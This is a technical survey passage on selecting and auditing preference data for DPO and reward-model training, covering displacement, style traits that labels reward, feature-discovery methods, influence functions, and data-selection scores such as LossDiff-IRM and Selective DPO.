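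Researchers still disagree about what causes the displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response, as intended, and of responses with similar meanings. The paper suggests that such spillover between many pairs may cause the displacement, although Razin and colleagues had produced it with a single prompt. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes more of it to the logarithm in the loss, which can let the rejected response dominate the update. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by changing the loss rather than the data.

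A small distance between two responses raises their DCRM, whereas under CHES similar responses are a risk. Two nearly identical refusals are a poor pair by both measures, since their margin is close to zero and their DCRM is therefore low. The scores may conflict for "Ten minutes is enough" and "Four minutes is enough", where the margin is large and most of the text is the same. Huang and Goyal's higher win rates suggest that small distances did no serious harm in their chat experiments. They did not report how the probability of the chosen responses changed, so it is unclear whether the same selection would be safe for refusals or mathematics.

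### Traits that repeat across pairs

A score computed on one pair at a time cannot detect a style that is a problem only because thousands of chosen responses share it. In the table for Llama 2, the pairs from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B had a higher DCRM (2.08) than the pairs from Mistral 7B alone (1.59) but gave a lower win rate. Gemma wrote all the chosen responses in the Gemma and Llama 3 pairs, so its habits always appeared in the chosen response.

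Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure such patterns by how well a single trait predicts the label. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a classifier that sees only whether each response has the trait reaches an accuracy of

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\theta_c)-p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

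where $p_f(\theta_c)$ and $p_f(\theta_r)$ are the shares of responses with trait $f$ from the two models. If the first model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, headings alone predict the label 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models do not change this number.

The overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose the first model uses headings 40 percentage points more often on mathematics prompts and 40 points less often on an equal number of chat prompts. Headings don't predict the label over the whole dataset, but they predict it 70% of the time within each type of prompt. A policy can easily distinguish the two types and learn to use headings differently for each.

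Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on a dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge model, which raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They then replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. Averaged over several such pairs of models, the score fell by 0.14 points. This method does not always fail, since Geng and colleagues had matched Tülu 3 with data of this kind. Taking responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the models tested. With more models, the one that uses more headings writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, but this does not help if stronger models generally use more headings.

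Moya and colleagues correct such habits by adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style. They make a tie by changing the style of a chosen response, and label either version as better with equal probability. A policy that ignores the style should have an implicit reward margin of zero on the tie. If the margin is $m$, the expected benefit of adding the tie is proportional to

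$$m\tanh(m/2)$$

under a simplified model of the policy and the ties. A tie with a margin of 1 is therefore worth about 90 times as much as one with a margin of 0.1. In their experiments, choosing ties with large margins reduced the reliance on style about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. The method only works for traits that a developer knows how to change without making the response better or worse.

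## Finding out which traits a dataset rewards

A developer needs to know that the labels reward a trait before correcting for it, for example by adding ties. Length and headings are obvious traits to check, but labels can also reward jokes or penalize any mention of the environment. Early work tested traits that researchers already had in mind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each response pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a model to predict human choices from them. Newer methods search the responses for traits that nobody listed in advance.

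### Features learned from the responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find traits. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each input from a few active features out of a longer list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognizable pattern.

The method first turns both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. An autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the trait and negative when response B does.

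At this point the features are only numbers. To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for it and describes how the responses differ. A smaller model, given only this description, then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. If these judgments don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the method discards the feature. An average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test.

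The labels enter only in the last step, which fits a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the trait is associated with being chosen when length is held constant. If $\beta_j$ is 0.6, raising the feature by one standard deviation increases the chance of being chosen from 50% to 65%.

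Developers can run the first two steps before paying for any labels, to check whether the responses differ in ways they care about. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show a preference for formality. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, with Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instructions as PRISM's. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values. These differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

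### What the labels favor

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets, including votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The table shows some of the traits they found and the change in a response's predicted chance of being chosen associated with each trait, in percentage points.

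| Dataset | Trait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
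| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | Gives a short, minimal response | −34 |

The features predict labels fairly well on some datasets and poorly on others. Across five datasets, they averaged 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, measured by AUROC. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so a list of traits for HH-RLHF leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from it. About half of the reward model's advantage on that dataset was already missing from the embeddings, before the autoencoder simplified them further.

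Annotators' explanations give some support to the features. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and the method never used these comments. A judge model matched 60.4% of the comments to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### Relabeling pairs that reward an unwanted trait

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically refused a toxic or sexual request and the other fulfilled it. Users nearly always chose the one that fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

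They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the reward model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the rest of the benchmark. They did not train a policy with the new reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

The users probably did want the answers they voted for, so these labels were not mistakes in the usual sense, and auditors looking for careless annotators would have had no reason to flag them. Swapping the labels replaced the users' preference with the developer's, which requires deciding what the model should do as well as finding the pairs.

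### Principles proposed by a language model

Another approach asks a language model to explain the labels directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a "constitution", a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output". The best constitution is the one that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible:

$$\arg\max_c\;\mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

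Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels that model $M$ assigns when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles.

A language model reads each pair of responses with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice. After the algorithm merges similar principles, the model applies each one to every pair, either choosing a response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by how many more labels they predict correctly than incorrectly.

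Language models can often predict people's preferences without a constitution, so reproducing ordinary labels would be weak evidence that a constitution works. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels on human-annotated pairs from AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs.

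They also tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Choosing the response that "provides a numbered list format" matched 62% of applicable labels in LMArena, 72% in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval. Choosing the response that put neutrality above information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% in LMArena.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, keep the voting step but mainly use a fixed list of 40 traits, which makes datasets easier to compare. For each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the response that shows more of it, or marks the pair as a tie. They then compute

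$$\text{strength}=\kappa\times\text{relevance}$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picks one response. Kappa is Cohen's kappa between these picks and the human labels, with chance agreement fixed at one half, so it equals twice the agreement rate minus one.

In a sample of 10,000 LMArena pairs, one response had more structured formatting than the other in 7,082 pairs, and users chose the more structured response in about 62% of these. This gives a kappa of 0.24 and a strength of 0.17. One response was more offensive in only 70 pairs. Users chose the more offensive response in 87% of these, but the strength is just 0.005 because so few pairs differ in this trait.

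Strength helps find traits that affect most of a dataset, but it can make a rare, important trait look negligible. Refusal has a strength of only −0.05 in LMArena, even though Movva and colleagues' reward model learned from the votes to prefer unsafe responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* can also miss such traits. When Movva and colleagues ran it on LMArena, none of its principles captured the preference for unsafe responses. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 top principles were significant predictors of the labels, compared with 43 of 50 features from Movva and colleagues' own method.

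The same analysis works for labels from judge models. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo's labels rewarded longer responses with a strength of 0.38, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared several ways of finding the traits that judge models prefer, using more than 27,000 pairs. Sparse autoencoders produced much more interpretable features than the other methods and predicted the judges' decisions about equally well.

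### Equal noise, opposite habits

Suppose two datasets contain the same pairs, each with a refusal and an answer to a questionable request. Annotators choose the refusal 80% of the time in one dataset and the answer 80% of the time in the other. In both datasets, two annotators would agree on 68% of pairs, reward models could reach the same accuracy, and randomly flipping labels would do the same damage. Yet a policy would learn to refuse from one dataset and to comply from the other. If a developer mixed them equally, the labels would split evenly and the policy would learn neither habit.

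Real datasets differ in this way too. The table, calculated from the kappas in *Feedback Forensics*, shows how often annotators chose the response with more of a given trait. The parentheses show the share of pairs in which the responses differed on that trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 68% (96%) | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| Refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) |
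| Compliments the user's question | 74% (14%) | 57% (17%) | 58% (7%) |
| Agrees with the user even if the user is wrong | 32% (2%) | 65% (5%) | 46% (5%) |
| More offensive | 15% (1%) | 87% (1%) | 29% (2%) |

All three datasets reward length, but LMArena and MultiPref differ on whether they reward or penalize refusals, offensiveness and agreement with a user who is wrong. The percentages for these traits are based on few pairs. The prompts also differ between datasets, so refusing may be a good response to most of the requests that models refuse in one dataset but a bad response to most of those in another.

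Preferences about length and format can also differ within a dataset. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions for two groups of PRISM annotators from different parts of the world. One group's principles favored concise responses and the other's often favored more detail, though the groups contributed only 30 and 80 pairs. Prose was the least popular trait overall in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred it to lists.

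Whether preference datasets appear to reward flattery depends on how researchers define it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though the data also rewarded truthful responses. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from the PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS datasets. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

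Validation can be appropriate, since the user is sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for this in its analysis of LMArena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A developer worried about flattery should therefore look at pairs in which the user is wrong, because an average over all pairs mixes deserved and undeserved agreement.

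### Traits in a reward model's scores

A trait that predicts the labels may still have little effect on a reward model trained on them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) therefore study the rewards themselves. They used two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each text in HH-RLHF had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the training was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident.

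They then fitted the rewards to the features:

$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau \beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The constant $\alpha_i$ differs for each prompt, so it absorbs the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the "feature imprint", or how many points feature $\tau$ adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

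The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model trained on it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the dataset thus taught the model to reward harmlessness. The model still rewarded eloquence, but less.

Revel and colleagues also measure "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. This share was 26% after training on HH-RLHF, including 8% of pairs that the model without HH-RLHF had ranked as labeled.

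Alignment resistance is the reward model's error rate on its training pairs, so, like the committee votes in the audit by Yeh and colleagues, it mixes the model's mistakes with the annotators'. Many of the labels may be wrong, although the term implies that the reward model is at fault. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with 86% of the labels that both reward models had matched, but only 34% of the labels that neither had matched.

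### Correlated traits, uncertain names and causes

Traits often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one the annotators liked. In LMArena, the responses that Gemini marked as more factually correct also tended to be longer, more confident and more structured. Movva and colleagues hold length constant but otherwise estimate each trait's effect separately, so the estimate for one trait can include the effect of another that usually accompanies it. Putting all the traits into one regression helps only if enough pairs contain one trait without the other.

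The names are also uncertain. When Movva and colleagues had a model make judgments based on each feature's name, the average correlation with the feature's values was only 0.33, before they removed the features that failed this test. Findeis and colleagues compared Gemini's trait judgments with those of two people on 101 pairs. When both Gemini and the people considered a trait relevant, they picked the same response 95% of the time for length but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. We can therefore be less sure that a dataset rewards correct answers than that it rewards long ones.

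Even an accurately named trait may not be the reason annotators chose a response. Community Alignment's labels seem to show a strong dislike of sustainability, yet 75% of its annotators described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. When Movva and colleagues read the response pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying secondhand. The annotators probably disliked the digression, but a reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability even in answers to questions about it.

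Researchers can test cause more directly by changing a trait while keeping the response's meaning. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite the style of 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and the share of those pairs that the reward model ranked as labeled fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. When the rewriting made a rejected response more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch from agreeing with the label to contradicting it rose by 12%. The experiment tested only the reward model, so researchers would have to show people the rewritten responses to learn which traits influenced the annotators.

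## Scores that depend on the model being trained

Most of the scores described so far give a preference pair the same value whichever model is trained on it. DCRM and CHES are partial exceptions, since Huang and Goyal use the reference model's probabilities in DCRM, and CHES uses a model's hidden embeddings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that quality depends on the model as well as the data, because a pair that helps one model can harm another.

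For example, a model that doesn't know how long to boil an egg can learn it from the egg pair, but a model that already knows may mainly learn to write longer answers, because the chosen response is also longer.

### From leave-one-out training to gradients

The most direct way to measure a pair's value is to train the model with and without it and compare the results on validation data. One training set that Zhang and colleagues used has 48,908 pairs, so measuring every pair this way would take 48,909 training runs. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the same effect from a single run.

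Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss on $n$ pairs. Removing pair $d$ would shift this minimum slightly and change the validation loss by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta;d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(\theta;d)$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $d$, and $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)$ is the gradient of the average loss on the validation set. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive value means removing the pair would raise the validation loss, so the pair helps.

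For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries. Zhang and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients. A small training step on pair $d$ changes the validation loss by minus the learning rate times this dot product, so a pair has high influence if training on it also lowers the validation loss.

With the DPO loss, the influence becomes

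$$\mathrm{IF}(d)=\beta^2\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\Big\langle \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\big(g_w^{(i)}-g_l^{(i)}\big),\;g_w-g_l\Big\rangle$$

where $m$ is the pair's implicit reward margin, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $i$ runs over the $N$ validation pairs. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ comes from the DPO gradient, so a pair that the model has already learned has little influence. The inner product compares the direction in which the pair changes the model with the direction in which the validation pairs would change it. Both depend on the model's current parameters.

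### Low, medium and high influence

Zhang and colleagues computed the influence of 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, with 3,000 other pairs as the validation set. They trained two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, with DPO for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they sorted the training pairs by influence, split them into three equal groups, and continued training a copy of the model on each group. The table shows the results on 300 test pairs.

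| Training pairs | Loss on test pairs | Average margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | rose | fell below zero |
| Middle third | fell steadily | rose |
| Highest third | fell, then rose | kept rising |

The average margin and the average loss can rise together, as they did for the highest third, even though a larger margin means a lower loss for any single pair. If two test pairs both have a margin of 0.5, their average loss is 0.47. If training moves the margins to 4 and −1, the average margin rises to 1.5 and the average loss rises to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was overfitting to a narrow group of pairs.

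They therefore propose a truncated influence function (TIF), which keeps only pairs between two cutoffs:

$$\mathrm{TIF}(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta_{\mathrm{small}}<\mathrm{IF}(d)<\delta_{\mathrm{large}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The paper's explanation for the success of the middle third is that imperfect validation labels make extreme influence values unreliable. This seems incomplete, because random errors in the scores would make the highest third worse than it appears, but it should normally still be better than the middle third.

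Influence scores for single examples may also miss redundancy. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding up the influences of single examples gives an inaccurate measure of their effect as a group. If a thousand pairs all train the same behavior, each can have high influence even though a few would be enough.

### Two cheaper scores

Exact influence is slow to compute. For the 5,000 pairs, it took more than 3 hours with Qwen3 0.6B and almost 10 hours with Llama 3.2 1B on one H100 graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues approximate influence with two scores that need no gradients.

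The loss difference (LossDiff) compares the current model with an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d)=\ell(\theta;d)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{val}};d)$$

A positive LossDiff means that training on the validation set also lowered the loss on pair $d$. If the auxiliary model is one small gradient step away from the current model, LossDiff is proportional to the dot product of the gradients. In practice the auxiliary model trains for longer, but LossDiff's correlation with influence still reached 0.77 for Qwen3 0.6B.

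The other score is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which needs no validation set. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B but fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. This may be because margins grow during training, and the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ in the DPO formula then reduces the influence of the pairs with the largest margins.

The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores fall within a middle range, set by percentiles. Suppose the ranges for some dataset are −0.10 to 0.30 for LossDiff and −0.5 to 1.5 for IRM. The rule would then treat five made-up pairs as follows:

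| Pair | IRM | Loss, current model | Loss, auxiliary model | LossDiff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.12 | keep |
| B | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | drop, IRM too high |
| C | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.36 | drop, LossDiff too low |
| D | −1.2 | 1.46 | 1.39 | 0.08 | drop, IRM too low |
| E | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.51 | drop, LossDiff too high |

The model has already learned pair B. Pair C seems to conflict with the validation data. The model strongly prefers the rejected response in pair D, so its label may be wrong. Pair E agrees best with the validation data, but the rule drops it because training on the highest third led to overfitting.

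Scoring the 5,000 pairs took 2 minutes for Qwen3 0.6B and 5 minutes for Llama 3.2 1B, not counting training the auxiliary model. After one epoch of training, the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM overlapped by 77% to 78% with those selected by exact influence, compared with 67% to 70% for either score alone. Two random halves of a dataset would share 50% of their pairs by chance.

### Win rates after selection

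Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs for their main experiments. The table shows how often the model after DPO won against the same model before DPO on AlpacaEval prompts. All three selection methods kept the same number of pairs.

| Model | Share kept | All pairs | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
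| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

LossDiff-IRM did best for all five models, while random selections of the same size did about as well as the full data. Zhang and colleagues also used three other sets of prompts and a second training method, SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its implicit margin exceeds 1. Over all these tests, they report an average relative improvement in win rate of 13.58% compared with using all pairs, which is a gain of about 8.9 percentage points.

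The comparison somewhat favors LossDiff-IRM, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its cutoffs and the competing reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters. But the extra validation pairs do not explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues added these pairs to the training data instead, Llama's win rate fell from 78.4% to 73.2%.

For Pythia 410M, selecting pairs by exact truncated influence gave a win rate of 86.2%, close to the result for LossDiff-IRM. This supports the approximation, but it doesn't test whether the middle third is better than the highest third. LossDiff-IRM also removes fewer pairs than keeping one third of the data would. For Llama, each score alone kept 80% of the pairs, and both together kept 64%. The win rates are therefore evidence for removing extreme pairs rather than for training only on the middle third.

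Most of the discarded pairs seem to be weak rather than harmful. Llama trained with DPO on these pairs alone still had a 61.2% win rate over the model before DPO. After the same training, Qwen3 won 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, but only 46.9% on 80 other prompts.

### Alignment potential

Implicit margins are all zero before training, so they cannot rank pairs at that stage. LossDiff-IRM avoids this by training the model for an epoch before scoring the pairs. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) instead uses SimPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

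They wanted to resolve a conflict between two common rules. One selects pairs with a large reward margin, which they call the explicit margin. The other selects pairs with a small implicit margin, because the policy does not yet distinguish the two responses. When both margins are large, the rules disagree. The metric that Huang and colleagues propose, alignment potential, subtracts one margin from the other:

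$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The idea comes from the derivation of DPO, in which the optimal policy's implicit margins equal the explicit ones. The egg pair has an explicit margin of 1.5. After a few training steps, its implicit margin under DPO's implicit reward is 0.14, so its alignment potential is 1.36. The potential would fall to zero once the implicit margin reached 1.5.

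The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points higher than the correct one, while the policy preferred the correct answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the formula would give the same low score to a pair on which the reward model was right and the policy was confidently wrong, even though training could help most on such pairs.

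Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the pairs in two datasets and trained one Llama and one Gemma model with SimPO. Selection by alignment potential gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than those from random selection. It also beat selection by either margin alone.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had the models rewrite 10,000 prompts and answer the new ones, then added the 10,000 highest-scoring new pairs to the original data. For Llama, choosing these pairs by alignment potential instead of explicit margin raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 points with DPO and 2.6 with SimPO. For Gemma, the gains were only 0.6 and 0.1 points.

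The result also depends on $\beta$, which scales the implicit margin. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the metric ranks pairs almost entirely by explicit margin, and if $\beta$ is very large, almost entirely by implicit margin, so developers have to tune it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested alignment potential. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama's win rate was 80.9% with alignment potential and 87.1% with LossDiff-IRM, while Qwen3's was almost the same with either method (71.1% and 71.5%). RS-DPO, which samples new responses from the model itself and builds pairs using a reward model, reached 84.8% for Llama and 74.1% for Qwen3. Creating new pairs can therefore work better than selecting existing ones, as it did for Qwen3.

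### Selection by learned difficulty

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) rank pairs by how hard they are for a model to learn. They define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They measure this on pairs outside the training data so the order of the training data does not affect it.

Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of computation, so their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss instead. It splits the dataset into random halves, trains a model on each half, and computes each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. After three splits, every pair has three losses from models that did not train on it. The average loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. Selective DPO then trains on the easiest pairs, in order from easy to hard.

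The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Selective DPO trains on the easiest 50% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, while the other methods train on all the pairs.

| Method | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, unadjusted | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
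| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by a wide margin, though longer responses account for part of the unadjusted gain. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the training order.

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabeled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, training on those pairs still did harm. But a substantial minority of the original labels could still be wrong, because if 30% were, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. Hard pairs also did more harm in UltraFeedback than in a smaller dataset with cleaner labels, which suggests that label noise contributes.

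*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, selecting pairs with small implicit margins because these pairs produce larger gradients than pairs with large positive margins. If a model's ranking agrees with the label on 70% of unseen pairs, the hardest half contains the 30% with negative margins and the 20% with the smallest positive margins. Selective DPO would discard the pairs with those small positive margins. However, a large gradient only means that a pair changes the model a lot, possibly for the worse.

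### How much models differ

The success of a model-dependent score is only indirect evidence that quality depends on the model. LossDiff-IRM could beat GPT-4's scores because it is better at finding pairs that are bad for every model. Zhang and colleagues report that the selected pairs overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families, but different selections can be equally good.

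A more direct test is to train one model on data ranked for another. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ordered by difficulty scores from a 3-billion-parameter model. This helped, but slightly less than using the larger model's own scores.

They also found that the order in which pairs became learnable was similar across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models could use more of the ranking. In a separate test with Qwen 2.5 models, the share of the data that worked best rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

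*Less is More* (2025) likewise reports a strong correlation between the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only a weak one between implicit margins and a reward model's margins. Quality therefore seems to depend partly on the model, but related models rank much of the data similarly. A small model could do a first round of scoring for a larger related model with much less compute.

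### Influence functions on reward models

Researchers have also used influence functions to find faulty labels in reward model training data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a set of 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favor longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favor flattery or excessive agreement.

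To find the length errors, the method computed each pair's influence on a validation set whose chosen responses were both helpful and short, and treated pairs that increased the loss on this set as suspect. It detected the planted errors with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on outliers or the reward model's uncertainty. It also detected more of the errors than GPT-4o at the same false alarm rate.

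Min and colleagues then searched the original labels and asked people to check the 100 most suspicious pairs for length bias. The reviewers judged 47 labels wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 pairs ties. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 labels wrong. The method is a good way to choose pairs for human review, but automatically reversing the flagged labels would have corrected 47 errors and introduced 38.

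The approximation retains some information about curvature and compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, preparing the compressed gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds. A developer could therefore try several validation sets without preparing the gradients again.

Removing harmful pairs has produced weaker results. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Dropping the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full data, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

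They also compared influence functions that include $H$ with the plain dot product of gradients. The dot product was better at finding helpful pairs, but about as good as random selection at finding harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues used the dot product, so their analysis may have this weakness too, although the result comes from one small reward-model experiment and may not carry over to DPO.

### The choice of validation set

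An influence score measures whether a pair helps with the validation set, which may not mean it helps the people who will use the model. For example, a validation set split off from UltraFeedback has the same kinds of labels as the rest of the dataset. If those labels favor long responses too much, a pair that teaches a model to write at length can look helpful.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem in personalized writing, where the training objective can improve while the writing gets worse. This is more likely when preference signals are noisy or automatically generated, because superficial style can then dominate the loss.

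Zhang and colleagues tested how much errors in the validation set matter by randomly reversing some of its labels. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.1% with no reversals to 80.4% with 40% reversed, but stayed above the 78.4% from training on all pairs. This suggests that the method tolerates random errors and that some of its benefit does not depend on the validation labels. The experiment did not test the effect of systematic bias in the validation set.

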